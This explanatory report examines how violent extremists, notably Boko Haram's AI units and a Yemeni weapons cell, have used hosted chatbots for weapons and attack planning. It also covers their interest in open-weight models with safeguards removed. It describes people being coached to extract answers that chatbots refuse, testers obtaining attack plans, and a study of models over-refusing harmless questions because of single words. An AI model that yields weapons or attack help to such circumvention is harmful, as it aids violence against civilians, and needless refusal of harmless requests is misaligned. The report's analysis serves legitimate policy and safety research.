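# Violent extremists' use of generative AI for weapons and attack planning, and their turn to models without safeguards

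## The models, the users and the meaning of uplift

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Most people use it through a chatbot to draft letters, look things up or get advice. Some violent extremists (people who use or prepare violence for a political, religious or other ideological cause) have used chatbots to research weapons and plan attacks. The companies behind the best-known chatbots try to prevent this. Extremists have also taken an interest in models that anyone can download and that answer every request because somebody has removed the protections. Terrorism researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about how much danger either practice adds. Part of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between different models, users and senses of "help".

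### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A chatbot runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a question into an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main stages in which developers set the weights. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and gives the model most of its facts and skills. During post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data.

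*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR/Michigan Public, 2026) describes large numbers of workers who teach models when and how to refuse. Much of the remaining work is automated. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. An existing model writes answers with the company's content rules in its prompt, and a second model filters out the unsafe ones. The new model is then trained on the remaining questions and answers, with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it learns to follow the rules without being shown them.

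In the next stage, the model writes its own answers, and two scoring programs grade each one from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two grades. A very helpful but plainly unsafe answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A polite refusal that points to a safe alternative might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.5. Training adjusts the model's weights to favour answers with higher rewards. OpenAI's older method rewarded the model simply for refusing when it should, whereas the newer one leaves room for a partial answer that is general enough to be harmless.

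None of this removes the underlying information from the model. Yuan and colleagues show an earlier OpenAI model refusing one version of a technical question but answering in full another version that asked for exactly the same thing, so the model contained the answer even when it refused.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that a model can learn to refuse requests because of surface features, such as a single word. The researchers took 256 harmful requests and paired each with a response explaining what was wrong with it. They picked five common words that sound risky, including "shoot", and trained a separate version of a model for each word. For each version, they added an explicit refusal only to the responses, about 51 of them, whose requests contained the chosen word. They then asked every version 250 harmless questions, 50 for each word. Each version answered fewer of the questions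 that contained its own word and treated the others much as before. The version trained on "shoot" might therefore refuse to tell a user where to shoot a good photograph. The training set was small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how firmly commercial chatbots refuse.

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of NC State proposed a general explanation for this in 2026. They hypothesise that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model to make one choice, whether to fulfil a request or refuse it. Erasing the model's knowledge is much harder. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before pre-training, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it.

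Because trained refusal sometimes fails, companies add other layers. Filters check the user's question and the model's answer. Staff and monitoring software look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. "Safeguards" means all of these, including trained refusal. Trained refusal is in the model's weights, while filters and account checks are part of the service around the model and work only as long as somebody runs that service.

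### Hosted and open-weight models

Users can reach a hosted model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only through a company's own service. The model runs on computers the company controls, so the company can log what people ask, block an answer, suspend a user or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file, usually on a model-sharing website such as Hugging Face. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and alter it. The questions and answers can stay on the user's machine, where the developer cannot see them.

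Two OpenAI releases show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

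Some control over open-weight models is still possible. Many people use them through an inference provider, a company that runs the models on its own computers for paying customers and can monitor those customers and cut them off, much as OpenAI can. A repository can also delete its copy of a model. Bengio and colleagues regard deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can still find a saved or reposted copy and run it without a provider.

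Outsiders can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of these "stripped" models, which no longer refuse requests.

Most reasons for wanting an open-weight model are ordinary. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, researchers can study the model directly, and developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Users also give up little capability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best hosted ones. The later *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months. A capability that only hosted models have today is therefore likely to appear before long in open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

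### Three kinds of user

Broekaert and Clarke complain in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that writing on terrorism sometimes treats violent extremists of any creed as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. The mistake is easy to make because the word "terrorist" covers at least three kinds of user, who want different things from a chatbot and leave different traces.

Armed organisations such as Boko Haram, the jihadist group that began in Nigeria, have members, money and a chain of command, and often people with practical experience of weapons. They can have one member learn an AI tool and teach others, and can check its output against what their members already know. *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) discusses how Boko Haram and similar groups use AI to become more deadly, and the problems they have with the technology.

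Online extremist communities are looser, made up of chat rooms, channels and forums where sympathisers trade propaganda, advice and boasts. Most participants will never attack anyone. Researchers see what participants say, which is hard to verify. Michigan Public relays a case from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremist activity. A participant in a chat room that supported the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI for attack research. The post is good evidence that people in that room were interested in such models, but weak evidence that the participant used one as claimed, and even weaker evidence that its answers were useful.

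A lone attacker plans violence without direction from an organisation, often after radicalising online. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) points out that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and argues that easier access to information therefore especially helps lone attackers and small groups. This is plausible because a person working alone has no colleague to ask, but they also have no colleague to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

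Evidence about one kind of user is thus a poor guide to the others. A beginner might gain a lot from a chatbot even if an organisation with experienced weapon-makers gains little. ‌Useful answers to a lone attacker don't show whether a group with its own specialists would ask for help. People in a chat room may be much more enthusiastic about chatbots than their actual use suggests, while a secretive plotter may use one daily and never mention it online. The records also differ by kind of user. Much of what the public learns about lone attackers comes from police and courts, which see the people who attacked or got caught, months or years late.

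### Uplift and disposition

Uplift is how much more a person can find or do with a model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply the idea to harm and use as the baseline the tools people already have: search engines, published documents and common software. But a claim that a model "provides uplift" can mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a paper from the research organisation RAND counted any improvement in human performance as uplift, that the UK's AI safety institute reserved the word for help to bad actors, and that OpenAI rarely used the term and meant by it the improvement of one model over the last.

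An invented example makes the narrower sense concrete. A washing machine will not drain, and its owner has never repaired one. With a search engine the repair takes ten hours, many of them lost in forum threads about other machines. With a chatbot it takes four. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio,

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it,

so that a value of 1 means no gain. Measured in repairs per hour, the owner goes from 0.10 to 0.25, and U is 2.5. The machine works in the end either way, and the whole of the uplift lies in time.

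Suppose twenty novices have a single weekend to do the job. If eight succeed with a search engine and twelve with the chatbot, U is 1.5, and the gain is in reliability. If the fault is so obscure that none of the twenty can trace it with a search engine but three can with the chatbot, the gain is in reach, because some people can now do what they could not do at all before. The ratio then has no finite value because the baseline is zero, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a flag that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. The flag is sensible but sensitive to chance, since U would have been 3 if just one novice had succeeded by luck with the search engine.

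The chatbot can also slow the repair. If it describes a valve that this machine does not have, and the owner spends eight hours looking for it, the repair takes twelve hours instead of four and U falls to about 0.83. The AI made similar errors in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), where it gave volunteers false details about the laboratory's equipment and badly confused them. A professional repairer might need one hour with or without the chatbot, so U would be 1.

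The baseline can also change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines now include AI, so a comparison group limited to internet access may still be getting AI help. If an AI summary at the top of the search results cuts the owner's ten hours to six, the chatbot's ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.5, even though the chatbot is as good as before. Any figure for uplift therefore depends on the person, the task and the point of comparison as much as on the model. An organisation with trained people would most likely save time, while the worry about a lone attacker is that AI could help them do things they otherwise couldn't.

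A model's disposition is what it will do, as distinct from what it can do. A model helps a user only if it answers the question and gets the facts right, but tests that count refusals measure only disposition. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. They say it usually ends once a harmful answer appears, before anyone has asked whether a person could have used that answer or found the same information with an ordinary search. Removing a model's safeguards changes its disposition but does not by itself add knowledge, so the uplift from the altered model depends on what the original had learned and how much of that survives the alteration.

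There are three competing views of the danger. The first is that AI is already part of terrorist operations. The second is that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. The third is that models without safeguards are the lasting danger, whatever hosted services achieve. These views differ on four questions: what documented plots and attacks show, what AI offers beyond a search engine, how far hosted services can keep violent users out, and whether anyone can protect a model after its release.

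## The view that AI is already part of terrorist operations

In *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a July 2026 report whose title quotes a former Boko Haram commander, Antonia Juelich argues that chatbots have become part of how the group fights. Members consult them about weapons and tactics, and the group sets aside people, money and equipment for this work. Juelich leads work on international security at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge. Her conclusion differs from that of most research on jihadists and AI, which has dealt mainly with propaganda and has usually found that armed groups adopt the technology slowly.

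The parts of this argument need different evidence. Showing that members of an armed group used chatbots for military work is easier than showing that the group built an organisation around these tools, and much easier than showing that the tools made its attacks deadlier.

Juelich thinks other researchers missed the change because they study what jihadists post online. In the discussion that Byman and colleagues recorded in September 2026, she described supporters arguing over whether AI was un-Islamic, which made the whole movement seem reluctant to use it. Armed groups also have reasons to hide how they use chatbots, and a private question about a captured weapon doesn't appear on a propaganda channel.

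### The interviews

Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria, according to *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, an article in the American homeland-security magazine HSToday. They came from both main factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and its rival Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave some chance to go back over doubtful points.

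People who have left a jihadist group rarely want to discuss its weapons with a stranger. Juelich attributes her access to almost a decade of work on Boko Haram and a lot of trust-building, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a page from Maryland's centre for sharing security intelligence. ADF Magazine, a military magazine about Africa, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were well placed to describe how the group used AI, since ordinary fighters had little access to it, but less able to know how much it changed things for everybody else.

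Published accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Juelich dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same years. The earlier dates probably refer to the events the interviewees described, which Juelich says ran from 2023 to the first half of 2025.

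It is also a little unclear when the interviewees left. ADF Magazine says they were last involved in 2024, so either anything they said about 2025 came from people still inside, or some of them left later than the magazine reports.

### What former members described

The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, all of which are available as hosted services. Members apparently wrote mostly in English and Arabic.

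Members described using the chatbots at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, they asked about weapons and explosives and worked on plans. During the operation they asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they reviewed what had gone wrong. Many requests were for general information that also has peaceful uses, but others were about designing explosives and planning attacks, which the companies' safeguards are meant to block.

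The most believable example is the use of chatbots to identify captured equipment. Boko Haram gets much of its weaponry by raiding military bases, and its members did not always recognise what they had taken. They used to ask contacts in the wider jihadist network, then wait for an answer or for a visiting instructor. With a chatbot, commanders could identify an item in camp and learn how to maintain it. The uplift is the time saved, which does not require a very capable model.

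Former members also repeatedly told Juelich that their explosives had become more powerful and that they had learned to mount better coordinated attacks with smaller units. One former fighter recalled sending out a large force that lost nearly a third of its men, and said the group had learned from AI that a much smaller force was sometimes enough. Some said that the advice had reduced deaths in their own ranks. These claims about AI's effects rest on participants' recollections, and nobody has published measurements to check them against.

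Armed drones are the closest thing in the testimony to a new capability. Other forces already had such drones, but ISWAP did not. Its members said that they had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received help from abroad before AI finally gave them the specific answers they needed. If their account is right, AI helped ISWAP gain a capability it had lacked, which is the kind of uplift that worries governments most. But the members may misremember how much AI helped, because people who succeed after trying several sources tend to credit the last one, even if the earlier ones helped more.

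Members also complained that the chatbots gave false answers and said that they still had to use their own judgement. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but others described people dying in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly. Either way, a group that learns from a chatbot still has to do the dangerous work of testing what it learns.

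### Trainers, units and accounts

Juelich found that ISWAP's adoption of AI was deliberate. Former members described repeated visits by foreign jihadists between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use it. The teaching began within about a year of ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. One session brought together some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The visitors, some of them linked to the Islamic State, supplied laptops, set up accounts, gave practical lessons and helped with problems afterwards. The lessons included how to get answers that the chatbots were supposed to refuse. JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

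Juelich attributes the speed to armed groups sharing knowledge of AI through the routes they already use to pass on weapons skills, drone techniques and battlefield tactics. Trainers did not need to build a new network because they could add AI to their existing lessons.

Both factions then set up units to handle AI. *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, puts them at 5 to 20 people. *The New Humanitarian*, in a piece republished by CounterVortex as *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, reported that the factions staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical posts, including bomb-makers and engineers. Such people know which questions to ask and can catch at least some of a chatbot's errors. The units worked behind the front line, where they questioned chatbots, turned the answers into advice for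 commanders and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions with several companies, helped by contacts outside Nigeria with links to the Islamic State.

Only mid-ranking commanders and above could use the chatbots themselves. Lower-ranking fighters sent questions through a commander or a member of the unit and got the answers back the same way. Boko Haram had similar rules for phones and the internet. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that the group relies heavily on coercion and does not trust its foot soldiers, so its leaders were unwilling to give them such a capable tool. Quite few people in Boko Haram may therefore have ever used a chatbot directly, even if the answers affected many more.

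Juelich thinks these arrangements make the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. If a faction relied on a single skilled user and he died or deserted, it would lose his passwords, his contacts and his knack for getting useful answers. A unit shares these among several people and can train a replacement. The faction pays for the accounts, and commanders already know where to send their questions, so the work can continue after someone leaves. Boko Haram has needed this resilience because members do leave, as all 27 of Juelich's interviewees had.

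The units depended on outsiders for training and for help with accounts, and a handful of people had to answer everybody's questions. Members told Juelich that their main problem was a shortage of technical expertise. They also reported refusals and suspended accounts, but considered both manageable.

### Mass-casualty weapons

Some former members told Juelich that they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the uses of AI they described were conventional, involving guns, explosives, drones and tactics. The leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons and thought them out of reach. They disagreed more about whether releasing such a weapon would be acceptable than about whether to acquire one. Juelich suspects that some groups would want one mainly for leverage, and she considers chemical weapons the more realistic danger for now.

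Openness to the idea in an interview does not show that Boko Haram has a programme to develop such weapons, and the testimony contains no sign that the group asked a chatbot for help with one. The testimony does count against the assumption that only apocalyptic cults would want these weapons, and Juelich points out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both tried to develop them. But a group that wants such weapons may still lack the laboratory, materials and trained people to make them, and AI supplies none of these directly.

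### How much weight the testimony can bear

Some of the interviews took place almost three years after the earliest events they covered. People are fairly reliable at remembering the kind of facts Juelich's account of the units depends on, such as whether there was a training session, who was in charge of the laptops and who was allowed to ask questions. They are worse at remembering where an idea came from, especially if they were consulting several chatbots, the internet and foreign instructors during the same months.

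Some former members may also exaggerate how advanced their group was, to make their own past seem more important or their story more interesting to a researcher. Others may credit a machine or a foreigner with a deadly improvement that they made themselves. Juelich's long experience with the group should help her notice such distortions. The interviewees also came from two rival factions that learned about AI through different contacts yet described similar arrangements, so a shared invention seems unlikely. Still, the same researcher interviewed both sides, and people who had used AI a great deal had more to tell her than people who had ignored it.

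The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem for any claim about results. Both factions had AI, so comparing them cannot show how either would have done without it. A before-and-after comparison would not settle much either, because the chatbots arrived with foreign jihadists who could have taught other military skills on the same visits. If a faction's explosives then improved, either the chatbot or the visitor could be the cause. Juelich acknowledges that many other factors could explain why a group becomes more powerful.

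She does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or claim that it made possible any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. She warns that smaller gains might add up and eventually let a group solve a technical problem that had defeated it. She also objects to the usual standard of worrying only when AI produces something new to the world. Chemical weapons have existed for over a century, she argues, but they would be a new capability for most terrorist groups. That is a fair point about what to look for, but it does not show how much AI has helped these groups.

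Juelich's evidence stops in the first half of 2025, and the models have changed since then. Some companies replied to her report that their safeguards had improved. She accepts that several have, but maintains that people can still get around the newest ones. In December 2026 she cited a finding from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Because those investigators were determined testers, their results don't establish whether Boko Haram's units still get what they want from the chatbots. The newer models are also more capable, so a unit that got past the safeguards would receive better advice than it did in 2024.

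If the companies identified the factions' accounts, they could test some of these claims by checking their logs for what members asked, how often the chatbot refused and whether its answers were any good. Even without those records, there is good evidence that Boko Haram used chatbots for military purposes, and nearly as good evidence that it organised their use. The claim that chatbots made its attacks deadlier is plausible, but it depends on the judgement of people who could not separate AI's contribution from everything else that was changing.

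### Other armed groups

The best evidence from outside Nigeria comes from Anthropic's own investigation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one involving what it called a "cell of threat actors" in northern Yemen. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the cell was running three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a long-range ballistic missile, and used Anthropic's coding tool in place of human software engineers.

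This evidence is stronger than Juelich's in one respect, because Anthropic investigated activity on its own service and did not have to rely on anyone's memory. The Yemeni cell also had the AI do some of the engineering, whereas Boko Haram's members asked for advice that they then had to act on themselves.

Some press headlines, however, go further than Anthropic's report. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Yemen Fighters Used Claude AI To Build Guided Rockets, Missiles* (2026) suggests finished weapons, but Anthropic reported that the cell had test-fired a guided rocket and that the test appeared to have failed. Anthropic also did not attribute the work to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Shalev (2026) points out that the company's report never names them, although his own headline, *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons*, does. The Associated Press wrote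 more cautiously of users in "Houthi-held Yemen". A weapons programme of this size in Houthi territory probably had some connection with the movement, but that is an inference from its location.

Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical of misuse. Of the six weapons cases it described, three were in China, two were in Russia, and one was in Yemen, the only one of these countries where a non-state armed group holds much of the territory. The Yemeni case shows that people in such a place can put a hosted model to serious military use, but not how many others do.

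Al-Shabaab, the jihadist group fighting the Somali government, is a counterexample. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University who had recently returned from Mogadishu, told Byman and colleagues that the group seemed somewhat behind Boko Haram in its use of AI. American air strikes have made its leaders wary of phones and the internet, which can give away their position. The group is also learning to use drones, with members trained by the Houthis in Yemen now teaching others. Bacon doubts that any organisation finds it easy to absorb two new technologies at once.

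Meanwhile, the Somali government has used AI-assisted cameras in Mogadishu to track vehicles, which has made al-Shabaab's car bombings much harder. Bacon says she does not know everything the group is doing, and she thinks the pressure might yet push it towards AI. Her account is still a reason not to treat Boko Haram as typical. The drone lessons do, however, support Juelich's argument about how skills spread, since they passed from one armed group to another and then down through the ranks.

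The evidence on other groups is thinner. Bacon says that the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan has turned to AI to produce propaganda in more languages. Outsiders can observe this propaganda directly, but it is not evidence about weapons. Klepper (2025), in *Making nightmares into reality*, reported for the Associated Press that militant groups were experimenting with AI even if they were not sure what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with Juelich's account of organised units unless Boko Haram was well ahead of the other groups or the others were hiding their use.

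Juelich infers from interviews with Nigerian former members that the Islamic State probably trained other affiliates as well. This is reasonable, because an organisation that sends instructors to Nigeria has little reason not to send them elsewhere. But it remains a guess until someone finds comparable testimony, seized devices or account records from another affiliate.

### What Juelich wants done

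In December 2026 Juelich proposed a range of steps for governments and technology companies. The steps she had set out in September, in her conversation with Byman and Bacon, follow closely from what her interviewees described. One was minimum safety standards for all providers, so that a group refused by one chatbot could not simply try another. She doubted that competing companies would agree on such standards by themselves and thought governments might have to step in.

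She also wanted companies to test their safeguards against organised adversaries. Tests that simulate a single user working alone will miss much of what Boko Haram had: coaching, shared methods, several accounts and the patience to keep trying. This recommendation depends only on former members' account of how they worked, so it is valid even if they overstated how much AI helped them.

Another proposal was a centre to combine warning signs from companies and governments. One company might see a few odd questions about a captured weapon, and another might notice a suspicious payment. Neither company would have much reason to act, but the two signs together might point to the same unit. The centre would have to decide how much customer data companies should hand over on weak suspicion, and an innocent user could easily ask a few odd questions too.

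Finally, Juelich asked security agencies to find out which groups are receiving training and from whom, which could show whether Boko Haram is an exception. She accepted that better safeguards at the hosted services would add little security in practice if people could freely download highly capable open-weight models.

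## The view that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming them

Sceptics accept that terrorists use chatbots, but argue that the tools mostly help them do what they did before, only faster and more cheaply. They also argue that there is little evidence so far of AI producing a new kind of attack. They base their case on how terrorists have chosen and learned to use earlier technologies.

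### How terrorists choose their tools

One version of the case starts from affordance theory. The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" to mean what an environment offers an animal. A tree may offer food, an escape from predators or a good view, depending on the animal. Applied to technology, the theory distinguishes a tool's features, which its designers choose, from what a particular person can do with it. In the 1970s, for example, Provisional IRA bomb-makers found that a cheap gadget sold to motorists worked well for a purpose its manufacturer presumably never imagined.

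If the theory is right, nobody can judge how dangerous a chatbot is from its features alone. The same accurate answer might help a trained engineer with a workshop but be useless to a teenager without one. Some tools also have false affordances, meaning they seem to offer something they do not, as when a chatbot gives a confident but wrong answer about a weapon.

In 2007 Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman listed nine qualities that attract terrorists to a weapon, among them that it is easy to obtain, uncomplicated and reliable. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and technology, later listed ten similar qualities of the technologies most useful to violent groups. CREST's *Emerging Tech and Terrorism* summarises her as arguing that most groups adopt a technology only once it is affordable, widely available, proven and easy to use. Nobody has properly tested either list against data, so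 the lists are more useful for deciding what to ask about a technology than for predicting who will adopt it.

Chatbots are free or cheap, need little training and feel private. The main limit on their use is internet access. In 2025, only 13 per cent of people in Chad and under 20 per cent in Mozambique were online, and both countries face serious terrorism.

Sceptics think chatbots do less for attackers than others claim. A chatbot can sort and summarise information about a target much faster than a person can, but terrorists were already studying targets from their laptops years ago. There are many frightening scenarios about new weapons, but hardly any evidence that someone has turned a chatbot's answer into a working method that nobody had used before. Terrorists do experiment, but they usually look for violent uses for ordinary things and rarely work at the frontier of science.

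History partly supports the sceptics. Terrorists were quick to use newspapers, television and social media, because terrorism depends on an audience, but they have been much more conservative about weapons. In the 2000s, politicians worried about weapons of mass destruction while attackers were returning to knives and vehicles. Chatbots don't fit this pattern neatly, because they are both a communication technology, which terrorists tend to adopt early, and a source of advice on weapons, where terrorists tend to be slow to change.

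Sceptics also worry about the harm a false alarm can do. Fear that al-Qaeda might obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. False alarms divert money and official attention from real threats. These episodes are a good reason to ask for evidence before spending heavily, but they do not show that the present warnings are wrong.

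### The Islamic State's record

Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar judgement by studying how the Islamic State has adopted technology. They describe four phases: early attempts go badly, the group refines its methods, it makes a breakthrough, and governments find ways to respond. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* describes the same pattern and attributes much of the second phase to manufacturers, who improve products for their ordinary customers and so help the group without it doing any research of its own. A group's clumsy early use of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that it will give up on them.

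Drones followed this curve. The Islamic State built an armed drone programme without a state sponsor, and CREST counts it and the Houthis as pioneers, which makes them exceptions to the rule that terrorists adopt technology late. Broekaert and Clarke cite a warning from the terrorism scholar Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he dismissed early concerns about drones. Analysts had pictured terrorists trying to copy large American military aircraft, which the United States would easily have shot down, but the Islamic State adapted small drones instead. People who look for AI-designed superweapons could make the same mistake and overlook more ordinary uses.

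Islamic State supporters began using AI before the group issued official guidance on it. They started making propaganda images with it around 2023, and in August of that year an unofficial outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. In 2024 an AI-generated news bulletin about the group's attack in Moscow started an argument over whether believers could use tools trained on data from disbelievers. In June 2025 the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan issued official guidance in its magazine, declaring AI a personal religious duty. The branch soon withdrew that claim as a mistake but left the rest of the article in circulation.

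Neither of the magazine's two bulletins on AI discussed planning an attack. One of its suggestions was to ask a chatbot for ideas for a religiously acceptable business, such as modest fashion.

Supporters discussed more ambitious uses. Broekaert and Clarke searched the channels of the group's main chat server in five languages and found people asking chatbots for help with explosives and with code for cyberattacks. Others proposed using AI to program drones. Most of what they saw was talk about what AI might do, with few reported results. Their search did not cover private chats, where people might be more willing to share results, so they could not tell whether anyone had succeeded.

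Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but only moderately worsens those that are more likely to happen. They set aside two matters that their historical method is poorly suited to studying.

The first is the rare extreme event. A "black swan" is a catastrophe that nobody expects, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "gray swan" is foreseeable but unlikely, such as a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack planned with AI, or an attack by a large swarm of drones. Past adoption patterns cannot rule out either kind. This is a substantial concession, because many of the people most worried about AI are worried about these events.

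The other exception is open-weight models. One Islamic State supporter recommended running them at home, where no company could report a user's questions to the police. An attacker also may not need the extra capability of the best hosted models. *Guardrails Under Test* judges that people can probably remove the safeguards from all open-weight models. A model without safeguards that is free, private and easy to adapt would meet most of the sceptics' criteria for a technology that terrorists adopt.

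### What information does not supply

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Subrahmanian and Byman (2026) expect AI to affect attack planning gradually. AI can organise information that is already online, fit it to the user's situation and suggest ways round a problem. But attacks often fail because the attackers are frightened, inexperienced or badly organised. The likely result is "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no great rise in sophisticated attacks.

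Materials are one obstacle that information does not remove, because an attacker still has to buy or steal them, which can attract attention. A chatbot might suggest a substitute for something unavailable, but the attacker would have to get hold of that too.

Building weapons also takes practice. Broekaert and Clarke distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can learn from a manual, from tacit knowledge, which they gain by doing a thing repeatedly. The Islamic State's engineers made their vehicle bombs steadily deadlier through trial and error. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, the quality of the bombs fell, mainly because so many of those engineers had died. Their deaths would have mattered much less if written instructions had been enough. A chatbot may be better than a manual here, since users can describe what went wrong and ask again, but it still cannot see their work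 or practise for them.

Chatbots have a more mixed effect on secrecy. Police may overhear any conversation with an accomplice, and hiding takes time away from preparation. A plotter who asks a chatbot needs fewer human contacts, which could make the plot harder to find. But a hosted service can keep a record of the questions, so the plotter may simply have replaced one risk of exposure with another.

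An attack also takes nerve, and a person who has planned one perfectly may still panic, freeze or change their mind. Chatbots might reassure a hesitant attacker, but there is little reason to think that technical advice would.

The history of unconventional weapons shows how much these obstacles matter. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited scientists, yet its 1995 chemical attack in Tokyo killed 13 people. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a government researcher with years of specialist experience. In 2016 a gunman inspired by the Islamic State, with no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people in Orlando. Three attacks prove little by themselves, but they suggest that expertise, which is mostly what AI supplies, has not been what made attacks deadly.

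Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that capability has limited mass-harm attacks more than motivation has, because carrying out an attack takes special knowledge and wanting to does not. Klempner thinks AI is narrowing the gap between motivation and capability. The sceptics could accept the first point, but they disagree about how much of "capability" is knowledge that a chatbot can provide and how much is equipment, skill and organisation.

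Subrahmanian and Byman also doubt that motivation matters so little. Even very violent groups have supporters they do not want to harm, and a large biological attack would be hard to control. Subrahmanian and Byman worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no such supporters. They are also the most likely to lack a skilled organisation, so AI could matter more for them than for the groups in most of the historical record.

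### The comparison with cybercriminals

Terrorists do not seem to have benefited from AI as much as other criminals. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) described their adoption as slow and piecemeal, while organised criminals were already using AI for fraud, fake identity documents and hacking. Even in propaganda, where extremists have used AI most, it was often marginal. Between January and May 2025, only about 2 per cent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities featured AI-generated content.

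More recently, Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that monitors extremist spaces online, found jihadist Telegram channels devoted to teaching members about AI, with serialised lessons on encryption and avoiding AI surveillance (*Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, 2026). They also found Islamic State supporters elsewhere asking one another for advice on "dark" models, which criminals sell for illicit use.

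The most organised sharing that Neves and Klein describe was among sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws do not bind them. Members shared prompts and links to their chatbot conversations, worked together to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They also promoted a specialised chatbot for legal advice. This shows people cooperating to use AI, but producing legal arguments is very different from developing weapons. Neves and Klein do not report how many channels or messages they examined, so their examples show that these practices exist but not how common they are.

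Neves and Klein still judge extremists to be well behind cybercriminals in both skill and scale. In one case, a small group of fairly unskilled hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. Neves and Klein also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which counted an 89 per cent rise in attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025. Another firm, Flashpoint, found a 1,500 per cent rise in discussions of malicious AI use between November and December 2025, but this figure is less useful because it covers a single month and measures discussion rather than attacks.

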